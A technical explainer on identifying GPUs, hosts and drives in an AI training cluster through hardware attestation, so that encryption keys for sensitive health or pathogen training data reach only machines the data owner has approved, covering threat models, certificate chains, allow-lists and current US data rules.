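# Identifying AI training hardware and restricting sensitive data to approved machines

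## The data, the machines and the threats

An organisation that trains AI on sensitive data can encrypt the data and give the decryption keys only to computers it has approved. To do this, it must be able to identify each machine, down to the individual chip, and withhold the keys from unapproved machines. Makers of data-centre processors already build in the main component this requires, a secret key unique to each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a report on its own identity and state, called an attestation. Cloud customers use attestations mainly to keep their data from the company that runs the servers. Governments are interested in the same mechanism because it might help them trace exported AI chips.

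### The cluster and the path of a file

Large AI models train on clusters of servers, or nodes, working together on one job. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for that purpose. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). NVIDIA (2025), the largest maker of these chips, publishes a reference design called the DGX SuperPOD, whose basic unit has 64 GPU nodes with eight GPUs each, or 512 GPUs. The example from here on is an imaginary cluster of that size. Its four storage nodes hold a 40-terabyte training set, divided into 6,400 encrypted files of 6.25 gigabytes each.

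Each GPU node is a complete computer. Besides GPUs, it has main memory, flash disks, network cards, and host processors that run the operating system and the training program. It also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the node or replace its firmware while the main system is down. In NVIDIA's design, four networks connect the nodes. The compute fabric carries intermediate results between GPUs, and the storage fabric carries files. An in-band management network carries logins and everyday services, and a separate out-of-band network connects the management controllers.

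A training file starts on the disks of a storage node, which sends it, still encrypted, over the storage fabric. The network card of a GPU node writes it into main memory. A program on the host processor then decrypts it, sorts the records into batches and copies the batches into the GPU's memory. Training reads the same data many times, so NVIDIA's design also caches files in main memory and on the node's flash disks. If the program caches a file after decrypting it, readable copies end up in main memory, on flash and in the GPU. The host handles the plaintext before the GPU does, so approving only the GPU would do little to protect the data.

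NVIDIA's design adds seven management servers to the 64 GPU nodes. Five of them (three that schedule work and two where users log in) also connect to storage, so they have a path to the files.

NVIDIA's guideline for reading from storage is 80 gigabytes per second for one unit, or 250 for a better-equipped one, so the whole 40-terabyte dataset can cross the storage fabric in 500 seconds or 160. For the link to the outside world, the company recommends at least two 100-gigabit connections. Two running at full rate would carry the dataset out of the building in about 27 minutes. An alarm that goes off afterwards is of little use, so the check has to come before the key is released.

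### Four questions about a machine

Suppose node 17 of the example cluster requests a file. The data owner first wants identification, which means knowing which machine is making the request. A serial number is enough for this. But software can be written to report any serial number, so the owner also wants authentication, which is proof that the number comes from the hardware it identifies.

A second-hand GPU from an online auction can pass authentication because it is a genuine GPU. Authorisation is the data owner's decision about whether a machine may have the data, and the manufacturer cannot make that decision for the owner. People often confuse the two and treat a manufacturer's certificate as a reason to release data. The owner enrols a machine by recording its identity and its expected hardware and software. An approved machine is one that the owner has enrolled and that passes the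 current checks.

A node's keys and answers also don't prove where it is. If someone unplugs node 17 and drives it to another city, it still holds the same keys and gives the same answers. Even if node 17 never moves, an impostor elsewhere can use a relay attack, passing the owner's challenge to node 17 and returning node 17's valid reply as its own.

### The cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a whole firmware image. In an attestation, a hash of firmware or settings is called a measurement, and the verifier compares it with the value it expects, called the reference value. A match shows that the firmware is the expected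 version, but not that this version is free of security flaws.

Public-key signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key *sk* signs a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and nobody has altered *m* since. A GPU's device identity key is a private key fixed at manufacture. It is meant never to leave the chip, because anyone who extracts it can impersonate the GPU from a laptop.

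A public key is only a number, so the verifier has to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as the serial number of one GPU. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and so on up to a root key, which the verifier obtained beforehand and trusts without further proof. This series is called a certificate chain. Every such chip the manufacturer has made has a chain that ends in the manufacturer's root key, including the chips it sold to the data owner's enemies.

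Signatures do not expire by themselves, so a thief could record a valid one and reuse it a year later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a signature that covers it. A valid reply then shows that the key holder signed after the verifier sent the nonce. It does not show that the machine at the other end of the cable holds the key, because that machine could be relaying the nonce to another that does.

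Encryption protects a file on disk and on the network, but a processor needs the plaintext in order to work on it. Confidential computing protects data during this stage by isolating the running program in hardware and encrypting the data in use, so that the operator's own software cannot read it. The program usually runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host cannot access. NVIDIA's product page lists support in three generations of GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) at up to 98% of normal speed, and extends the protection from virtual machines to containers and whole dedicated servers. Attestation, which NVIDIA describes as the gatekeeper, checks the hardware before the confidential mode starts. These protections keep the operator out of the virtual machine but do not stop a program inside it from copying the data elsewhere.

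### Data that could need approved machines

Health records and genomes are familiar examples of sensitive data. Nobody can change their genome after a leak, and a model trained on such data can memorise and reproduce parts of it. The model can therefore need the same protection as its training data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health, prohibits researchers from sharing generative models, or their parameters, trained on human genomes from the agency's controlled repositories.

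The newer case is data that could help a model design a pathogen. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects the early evidence that such data affects what models can do. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and it did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the same authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of SARS-CoV-2 that escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore lowers a model's capability, but someone who has the data can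 restore that capability by fine-tuning the model.

Their proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with controls that tighten as the hazard rises.

| Level | Data, in brief | Main controls proposed |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, audit logs, anomaly detection, rate limits |
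| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover between species and evasion of diagnostics, for viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users, hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance, for viral families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use; a trusted research environment with confidential computing |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening; the BDL-3 measures plus recorded provenance and facial recognition |

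A trusted research environment is a closed system. Researchers bring their code to it, and only checked results may leave. The "hardware keys" at BDL-2 are login tokens for people and do not identify servers. BDL-3 comes closest to requiring approved machines, but the proposal does not specify which chips would qualify or how anyone would verify them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that academic researchers mostly lack the hardware for confidential computing, and that durably hiding data from the people who work with it may be impossible. Existing research environments have also not hosted large AI training runs.

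The levels could be wrong. They are based on the assumption that functional data, such as measurements of what a mutation does, adds more to dangerous capabilities than sequences alone. The authors concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences only. If that approach generalises, much more data would need control, and much of it is already public. Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, also sees how much data to restrict as an open question. Yassif favours tiered access to the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce.

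*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, raises a different objection. Its author admires the scheme but suspects that it would have restricted much of the early research on SARS-CoV-2. Bloomfield and colleagues call for lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This addresses the concern for most of an epidemic, but it helps less in the first weeks, when somebody still has to decide whether the outbreak is significant.

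### What the current rules require

The United States has hardly any rules for pathogen data. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, find no federal framework for judging the dual-use risk of biological training data, and they recommend national risk tiers with common access controls. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind private laboratories as well as government grantees, though only for newly created data. NIH's draft policy on controlled-access data (Federal Register, 2025) would not fill the gap, because it exempts research that involves only non-human data. NIH took comments on the draft until 18 March 2026 (NIH, *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, 2026).

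Human data has stricter protection. NIH (2024) requires everyone who holds its controlled-access data to follow SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard has 110 controls in 14 families, according to WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025), a guide for researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. A companion document from NIH (2024) requires the repositories that distribute the data to meet a different NIST standard, SP 800-53, at its "Moderate" level. A later notice from NIH (2025) gave repositories until 25 February 2026 to meet its new security standards, and it mentions an earlier ban on access by institutions in countries of concern. The terms for software developers are even stricter about who gets access. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access*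 (2026) limits access to an approved lead developer and direct staff for two years at a time, and requires them to report a breach within 24 hours and destroy all copies at the end.

These rules govern which people, institutions and computing environments are approved, but none requires a particular chip or a signed report from one. The closest practice is at NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, where researchers may use the highest-risk data only in cloud environments, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. SP 800-171 requires institutions to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but an institution can meet that requirement with a network credential for the server, which contains no information about the GPUs inside.

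The word "attestation" can cause confusion because NIH also uses it for a person's promise. ABCD Study's *NIST attestation language* (2026), the wording for access to a large US study of child development, is a set of boxes to tick. An institution that still has security gaps counts as compliant if it has a plan to close them. A hardware attestation covers only one machine at one moment, and a plan for improvement cannot make up for a wrong measurement. It also cannot replace the promise, since a chip has no information about who is at the keyboard or whether a patient consented.

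WashU calls even the paper version of these controls time-consuming and expensive, and Michelman reported in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (2026) that scientists had begun to look for ways around them. Congress is considering more legislation. A June 2026 Senate bill would create a single point of entry to federal biological data (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). A September bill would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to strengthen the protection of biotechnology and genomic data (Starks, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, 2026).

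### Who might take the data

How much checking a cluster needs depends on which attackers its owner is worried about. It helps to rank the possible attackers by how much of the machine they control.

The weakest adversary is an outsider with no account and no access to the building. If outsiders steal the 6,400 files, they get 40 terabytes of data they can't read, provided the keys were stored elsewhere. The next adversary is another tenant, a customer who rents part of the same hardware and looks for data left in memory or a flaw in the isolation between customers. NVIDIA intends its reference design for a single tenant, so this adversary appears mostly in commercial clouds.

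A researcher with permission to train on the data can write a program that reads it. Checks on the machine won't stop this, because the program runs on an approved machine. Only limits on what leaves the cluster help against such an insider.

The operator runs the host software and the management controllers. On an ordinary server, this lets the operator read a customer's memory, load altered firmware or secretly replace node 17 with another node. Confidential computing and attestation are mainly meant to stop the operator from doing these things.

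An owner with physical access can do all this and can also open the case, attach probes to the memory, try to extract a device identity key, or move the node. The owner and operator are often the same company, but not always. A firm that puts its cluster in a rented hall has to consider the threat from whoever controls access to the hall. With exported chips, the physical owner is the suspected party and has years to work on them undisturbed.

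A state can also use legal compulsion, place agents among the staff, tamper with the supply chain and exploit a stock of unpublished software flaws. It may also target the chip's manufacturer. Every check depends on a small part of the chip, its root of trust, working correctly, and on nobody having misused the manufacturer's signing keys. A state that obtained those keys could issue valid certificates for chips that do not exist.

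The ranking is by attackers' resources, which don't always predict success. A determined thief's easiest way to get a readable copy of the example dataset is probably to recruit someone who already has a login.

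## Giving each GPU an identity that can be checked

The operator of a GPU node also runs the software that reports which GPUs are in it, so the operator could edit the hardware list that a data owner receives. The list is good enough for identifying the GPUs, but authenticating them requires something the operator cannot edit. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, this is a private key built into the chip.

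### The labels an administrator sees

Administrators query NVIDIA's GPUs through a management library. The table draws on NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, which documents the labels the library returns.

| Label | What it refers to | Who can read it | Who can change or copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Place in the driver's list of GPUs | Software on the node | The order can differ after a reboot, without anyone intending it |
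| PCI bus address | Where the GPU connects to the host | Software on the node | Staff change it by moving the card; a replacement in the same slot can take over the address |
| Board serial number | The circuit board, which carries a matching tag | Software on the node, and anyone who sees the tag | Any reader can copy it |
| UUID (universally unique identifier) | One GPU, permanently | Software on the node | Any reader can copy it |
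| Per Device Identifier | One GPU chip | Software on the node | Any reader can copy it |
| Host name | The server | Software on the node, and usually its neighbours on the network | The administrator sets it; on Blackwell and later GPUs, software can also store a name on the GPU itself |

These labels work well for inventory. A technician can match the serial number to the tag and pull out the right board. A scheduler that uses the UUID instead of the index can send a job back to the same GPU after a reboot.

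GPU UUIDs are not suitable for authenticating hardware to a remote data owner. NVIDIA describes the UUID as immutable, which may be true inside the chip, but the owner only receives text that has passed through the operator's driver, library and operating system. An operator who swaps one GPU for another can alter that software to keep reporting the old UUID.

People have faked GPUs this way in large numbers. The company io.net rents out other people's GPUs over a network and rewards the owners. In April 2024 its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The network had recently shown more than half a million nodes, and io.net's tests at first verified 120,000 of them, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers'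 gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a GPU's label is easy to fake.

### A key fixed at manufacture

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100, its main data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation. These fuses are tiny elements on the chip that the factory sets once. Nertney (2023) writes in the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all its copies of the private key. For the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

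A customer can't confirm either statement. If a copy of GPU 137's key remained after manufacturing, the customer couldn't tell from the GPU's signatures.

NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so outsiders have had to reconstruct much of what happens next. The fullest public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University. On a server with eight H100s, they intercepted the calls between NVIDIA's software and the GPU, extracted the certificates and reports, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

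It is still unclear which part of the GPU handles attestation. According to the patents, one small processor inside the GPU does, but according to a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, another does. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That seems right, but it also means that customers rely on a root of trust whose layout they know mainly from patents and guesswork.

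### From power-on to a signing key

When the GPU starts, it must first check that it is running NVIDIA's own firmware. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage before running it. On some boards, a separate controller chip begins the sequence, and the processors inside the GPU follow in a fixed order. The driver on the host supplies part of the firmware as two images. A processor inside the GPU checks the signature on the first image, which then checks the second.

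Secure boot blocks firmware that the operator has written or altered. It doesn't block an old version that NVIDIA signed before anyone found a vulnerability in it, or stop the operator from changing the GPU's security settings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, gives these gaps as the reason for adding attestation. A remote party needs to know which signed version is running and with which settings.

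The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than directly with the device identity key. It derives this second key pair by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. Nertney describes this step as deterministic and repeated at every full reset of the chip, so the same chip with the same firmware gets the same attestation key each time, and a change to the measured firmware produces a different one. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation public key, which ties that key to the chip.

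This fits a pattern called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), specified by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. In outline, the chip starts with a unique secret *u*. Before it runs the first piece of replaceable firmware, *f*₁, it computes

*s*₁ = F(*u*, H(*f*₁)),

where H is a hash function and F is a one-way function. It then blocks access to *u* until the next reset. The first firmware computes *s*₂ = F(*s*₁, H(*f*₂)) before it starts the second, and so on, and each stage makes its keys from its own secret. Suppose an attacker changes one byte of *f*₁. Then *s*₁ changes, every later secret changes with it, and the altered chip can no longer produce the keys that its old certificates describe. Because F is one-way, an attacker who takes over a late stage cannot work back to the earlier secrets.

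NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificates used by BlueField-3, a network processor. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. For GPUs, the verifier checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

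Because of this derivation, a list of approved GPUs should contain each chip's device identity key, which stays the same for the chip's life. A list of attestation keys would go out of date at the first relevant firmware update, and all 512 GPUs would fail verification at once.

### Five certificates

The verifier now needs to connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The first two come from the GPU, and the driver on the host supplies the other three.

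An attacker who controls the driver could build a false certificate chain with their own root key and correct signatures throughout. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy, then checks each signature up to that root. A key generated on a laptop fails this check because no certificate from NVIDIA covers it.

The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA service, using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. This step matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates expire within about a year. In a sample result from Intel's verification service, which covers NVIDIA's GPUs, the GPU's certificates expire on December 31, 9999 (Intel, 2026). A stolen device key would in effect stay valid until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked its certificate.

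So the chain excludes impostors that have no key from NVIDIA. The verifier still has to trust NVIDIA to guard its signing keys and to promptly revoke any that are stolen.

### The challenge and the report

A certificate chain is public, so the verifier also needs a fresh signature from the GPU. The verifier sends a nonce, which has at least 128 random bits in NVIDIA's procedure. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key.

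In the procedure Nertney describes, NVIDIA's software kit generates the nonce on the customer's side, and NVIDIA's online verifier stores each nonce for 24 hours to reject repeats. But server instances don't share these records, so a repeat that reached a different instance could be accepted. A data owner avoids this problem by generating the nonce on its own key server and checking that the result contains the same nonce.

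The messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from DMTF, an industry body for the management of computer hardware. It defines how a host asks a device for its certificates, challenges it, requests signed measurements and agrees on encryption keys. It does not define which measurements are acceptable. On the H100 the driver asks and the GPU answers. The same exchange also produces a shared secret, from which the two sides derive the keys that encrypt traffic between processor and GPU: 44 of them, adding up the list that Gu and colleagues give. (They also found leaks in some of that traffic, which affect confidentiality and not identity.)

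The report holds 64 measurement records. Each gives the type of measurement, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these version numbers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's signature on each file, and compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. If a hash matches none of the permitted values, the GPU is not in the expected state.

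NVIDIA signs the reference values and hosts them outside the customer's infrastructure, so an operator can't edit them. Anyone can look them up, and the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, has a wiki page showing how to query the service that hosts them. The service also covers NVIDIA's network cards and switches.

One of the two files is named "driver", but it does not contain hashes of the driver on the host. According to the reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. A developer in the thread had assumed that the file covered the host driver, but the attestation still passed after the developer compiled and loaded a modified one.

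That is a serious limit because the driver runs on the host and holds one end of the encrypted connection to the GPU. Even if the GPU is genuine, a malicious driver could read the training data before encrypting it. A separate attestation by the host processor therefore has to cover the driver. Intel also says that checking the GPU alone isn't a complete confidential-computing solution.

The developer also asked for a way to reproduce the measurements without the GPU, but the reply didn't include one. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is mostly closed, so even when every hash matches, a customer has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware is sound. Customers also have to trust NVIDIA about the GPU's protected state. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space from the host, with confidential mode off and then on. (Registers are small memory cells that control the hardware.)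 With the mode on, 99.78% of reads returned zero, which suggests that the GPU's internal firewall works. But 1,042 positions still returned values. Because NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, the researchers could not tell whether any of those was dangerous, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them.

After the comparison, the verifier issues a result with a separate entry for each check. NVIDIA's entries cover the GPU's model, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging functions are off, whether the nonce matched, and the status of every certificate chain. Passing does not by itself change anything on the GPU. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's current attestation tool, a user or control program must still set a GPU in confidential mode to "ready" with an explicit command before it accepts work. The tool can also attest supported GPUs outside confidential mode, so a data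 owner can authenticate a GPU on an ordinary server, but the server's operator could still read the data.

None of these checks rules out a relay attack.

### A genuine GPU, or GPU number 137

The checks so far show that a genuine NVIDIA GPU of a stated model, with the expected firmware, answered a fresh challenge, but they don't show which GPU it was. The data owner wants to know that it was GPU 137 of its own 512, which is the first of the eight GPUs in node 18 under the numbering used here.

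Suppose the operator removes GPU 137, sells it and installs a second-hand H100 of the same model. The replacement has its own fused key, an unbroken chain to NVIDIA's root and current firmware, and it passes every check above. Only the owner can catch the swap, with an allow-list of the device identity keys it has approved. The full condition for accepting a GPU is then

accept = *C* and *R* and *N* and *M* and (H(*pk*) is in *L*).

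Here *C* means that the certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root and contains no revoked certificate, *R* that the signature on the report is valid, *N* that the nonce matches, and *M* that the measurements match. *pk* is the public half of the device identity key, H(*pk*) is its hash, and *L* is the owner's list. NVIDIA's tools evaluate the first four terms, and the owner must evaluate the fifth. A list of 512 SHA-256 hashes takes up only 16 kilobytes, so the main work is collecting the right entries and keeping them current.

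The results contain the information needed to identify each GPU. In Intel's sample, two Blackwell GPUs in the same machine share one nonce and one model name, but each has its own 48-digit identifier. The risk is that nobody checks these identifiers. The sample also has a single true-or-false field that summarises all the GPUs in the request, and Intel describes it as the main one to check for a pass or fail. A key-release policy that checks only this field would allow any eight GPUs that pass to access the data, wherever they are.

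An operator with one enrolled GPU and seven unenrolled ones could pass a check of each identifier against the list by submitting the enrolled GPU's report eight times. The policy should therefore require the eight different identities that belong to node 18. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so the check takes one request per node and 64 for the cluster.

An allow-list also rejects legitimate replacements. When a technician replaces a failed GPU, the node loses access to the data until the owner enrols the new one. Parts fail routinely in a cluster of 512, so the owner will be under pressure to accept any genuine GPU instead, which would again include the second-hand H100.

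### Who does the checking

The verifier can be a service run by NVIDIA or a program run by the customer. NVIDIA has run its online service since July 2023, first for the H100, and added support for Blackwell in January 2025, according to its *Releases*. The customer sends the GPU's report and certificates and gets back a signed token with the results. The service's verifier runs in a protected and attested environment, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service. Using the service saves the data owner from maintaining verification software, but it also means that NVIDIA judges the report. Nertney notes that the service can apply its own policy when some measurements don't match in ways the verifier already knows about, and that the customer then applies its own policy to the result.

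NVIDIA has changed what counts as a pass before. Until December 2024, the service accepted reference values whose certificates NVIDIA had placed "on hold", a status it uses for pre-release drivers. Since then, clients have had to ask for such drivers explicitly. The new rule is better for sensitive data, but under the old one, a data owner who relied only on a "pass" would have been accepting pre-release drivers without knowing it.

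With local verification, a program on the customer's side does the comparison. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether this requires a network connection. *Integration Options* recommends local verification for isolated networks and promises no network dependencies after the initial setup, but a table on the same page rates its network dependency as "medium". NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the local program fetching reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA's cloud, and Intel describes its own local option in the same way. Because the more detailed descriptions agree, the promise of a network-free check probably does not apply to the standard setup.

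Gu and colleagues describe a local verifier inside the confidential virtual machine that will use the GPU. A remote data owner can trust the verifier's result only if the owner has first attested that virtual machine, because the operator could otherwise replace the verifier with a program that always reports success. The owner can also have the node send the raw report and certificates to the owner's server and verify them there.

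For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Nertney warns that revocation data can become outdated in disconnected systems. If NVIDIA revokes a stolen key on Monday and the site doesn't update its copy until Friday, the key still works there for those four days. For a cluster holding dangerous pathogen data, that may still be a smaller risk than a permanent internet connection.

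With all the ordinary attestation methods, the customer depends on NVIDIA's servers and terms. When NVIDIA's online verifier is down, Intel's service in its standard setup returns no token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire before the check finishes. Attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts, so an outage would do little to disrupt a training run in progress. It would be a bigger problem after a power cut, when all 64 nodes restart and request their keys at the same time.

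NVIDIA can also limit access to its verification services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an access key and slow down requests that lacked one. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*, a single key covers the verifier, the revocation service and the reference values, so a customer who loses the account loses access to all three. Ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed the format clients use to present the key, and older clients needed an update. Under NVIDIA's (2025) terms, the free version for research and development comes "AS-IS" and without enterprise support, so a hospital or laboratory should not rely on that version for key release.

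NVIDIA states that it collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity and certificates with each verification request, and keeps them for as long as it needs them to run and secure the service. It gives a similar notice for the reference-value service, so local verification does not necessarily keep this information from the company. This is a minor disclosure for most owners of medical data, but NVIDIA can use it to build a record of when each chip was submitted for verification and from what network address.

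Lastly, someone has to decide how to respond when a check fails. For a nonce mismatch, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests retrying with the same driver or a different one, and reporting the problem if it persists. This is sensible for a software fault, but a replayed report produces the same error, so a data owner should log every mismatch and treat repeated ones as a possible attack.

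### Caliptra and other makers' accelerators

Much of the trust described above is in a design that customers can't inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra to reduce the need for that trust. The project publishes the circuit design and firmware of a small root of trust that any manufacturer can build into a larger chip. This root of trust uses DICE to derive its keys. After delivery, the chip's owner can also add its own random data, which the chip uses to derive another identity key. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of the original secret could not reproduce that key.

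Researchers can study open source code for flaws, which is better than having to reconstruct a design from patents, but the code doesn't prove that the circuits in a delivered chip match the published design. Caliptra also covers only the root of trust, so the firmware on the rest of the accelerator can remain closed. A customer would still need the manufacturer's certificates, reference values and revocation service, or some substitute for them.

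Replacing the H100 with another accelerator in this procedure requires a separate key in every chip, a signed report that covers the data owner's own nonce, an identity in the result that can go on an allow-list, and a source of reference values and revocation status. NVIDIA documents all of these for its GPUs. A claim that a chip has "secure boot" or a "hardware root of trust" does not establish any of them, because a chip can check its own firmware at every start without ever giving a customer a report. AMD's host processors already provide the confidential virtual machine for NVIDIA's GPUs, as on Gu and colleagues' test server, but a buyer would have to establish each point separately for AMD's own Instinct accelerators.

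Google and Amazon mainly rent out their TPU and Trainium chips through their own clouds, so the company that would certify the chip also operates the host. A signed report could still protect a customer against one dishonest employee, or against a mistake that put a job on the wrong machine. But it would be weak evidence for a customer who distrusts the company as a whole, because the company would hold the root key. That customer would want an outside auditor to check how the company issues its certificates.

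Customers who rent NVIDIA hardware may not have access to the check either. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to the manufacturer's attestation. Their alternative uses no vendor key and tries to recognise the GPU by measuring how it behaves.

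## Enrolling hosts, storage nodes and network cards

An attacker can control the server that an enrolled GPU sits in, and that server handles the readable data before the GPU does. The data owner therefore also needs to identify the hosts, drives and network cards, and keep a register of which parts belong together.

### The host and its TPM

A server usually gets its identity from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds keys and records what the machine ran as it started. The TPM is either a separate chip on the main circuit board or part of another chip, such as the host processor. On servers it is typically an add-on that the buyer must specify in the order, according to the US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023). Some cloud machines have only a software TPM, which is poor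 evidence of the underlying hardware.

Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, often with a certificate from the TPM's maker. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) compares this key to a serial number, because it can't sign messages or attestations. For signing, the TPM creates a second key pair, the attestation key, and keeps the private half inside. To confirm that both keys are in the same TPM, the owner's enrolment server encrypts a random secret with the public endorsement key and attaches the name of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds that attestation key, so a machine that returns the right secret has proved that its TPM holds both keys.

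Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes three ways for Windows servers to decide whether to trust a TPM. An administrator can keep a list of known key hashes, check the certificate chain, or accept the client's claim without checking it. The last option offers no protection against a dishonest operator. As with GPUs, a data owner needs both the list and the certificate check.

The TPM also holds a set of platform configuration registers, which accumulate measurements during start-up. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, which replaces the old value *r* with

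*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the hash of the next piece of software and ‖ joins the two strings. Each stage measures the next before running it. If someone has altered the program that loads the operating system, the firmware records its hash before the altered program gets a chance to act. The program can extend the register further, but it has no practical way to return it to the value that the genuine version would have produced.

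*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how a module's registers are usually allocated. Even-numbered registers mostly hold measurements of code, and odd-numbered ones mostly hold measurements of the matching settings.

| Registers | What they record |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The main board's firmware |
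| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in cards |
| 4 and 5 | The operating system's loader |
| 7 | Secure-boot keys and policy |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the loader, such as parts of the operating system |
| 10 | Measurements by the running operating system |

To check a server remotely, the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the chosen registers with its attestation key, producing a quote. Because one register can combine thousands of measurements, the server also sends a log that lists them. The verifier recomputes the register from the log. If the two match, it compares the important log entries with its reference values. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend rejecting a quote that takes too long to arrive.

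Reference values are harder to get for hosts than for NVIDIA's GPUs. NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published them. The owner of the example cluster could inspect one GPU node closely, record its measurements, and compare the other 63 with it. The comparison would reveal a node that differs from the rest, but not an implant the supplier had put in all 64.

A quote mainly describes how the server started, so it may contain no trace of an attacker who later takes over a running program. Measurements also can't check the first code that runs, because that code takes the first measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves an enrolled TPM into a counterfeit device, the verifier may be unable to tell that device from the original. A TPM built into the host processor is harder to move than one on a separate chip.

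The TPM records altered software but does not stop it from running, so the data owner's key server has to refuse the machine. In a cluster with confidential virtual machines, the processor's signed report covers the software inside the virtual machine, while the TPM identifies the server underneath.

### What locking a drive achieves

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it writes with a media key that stays inside the drive. The host unlocks the drive by sending a password or another key. *Advances in Storage Security Standards* (Cox, 2015) describes Opal, a widely used standard for these drives. An administrator can divide an Opal drive into ranges, each with its own media key, and every range locks when the drive loses power. Opal protects a drive that is switched off and has left its owner's control.

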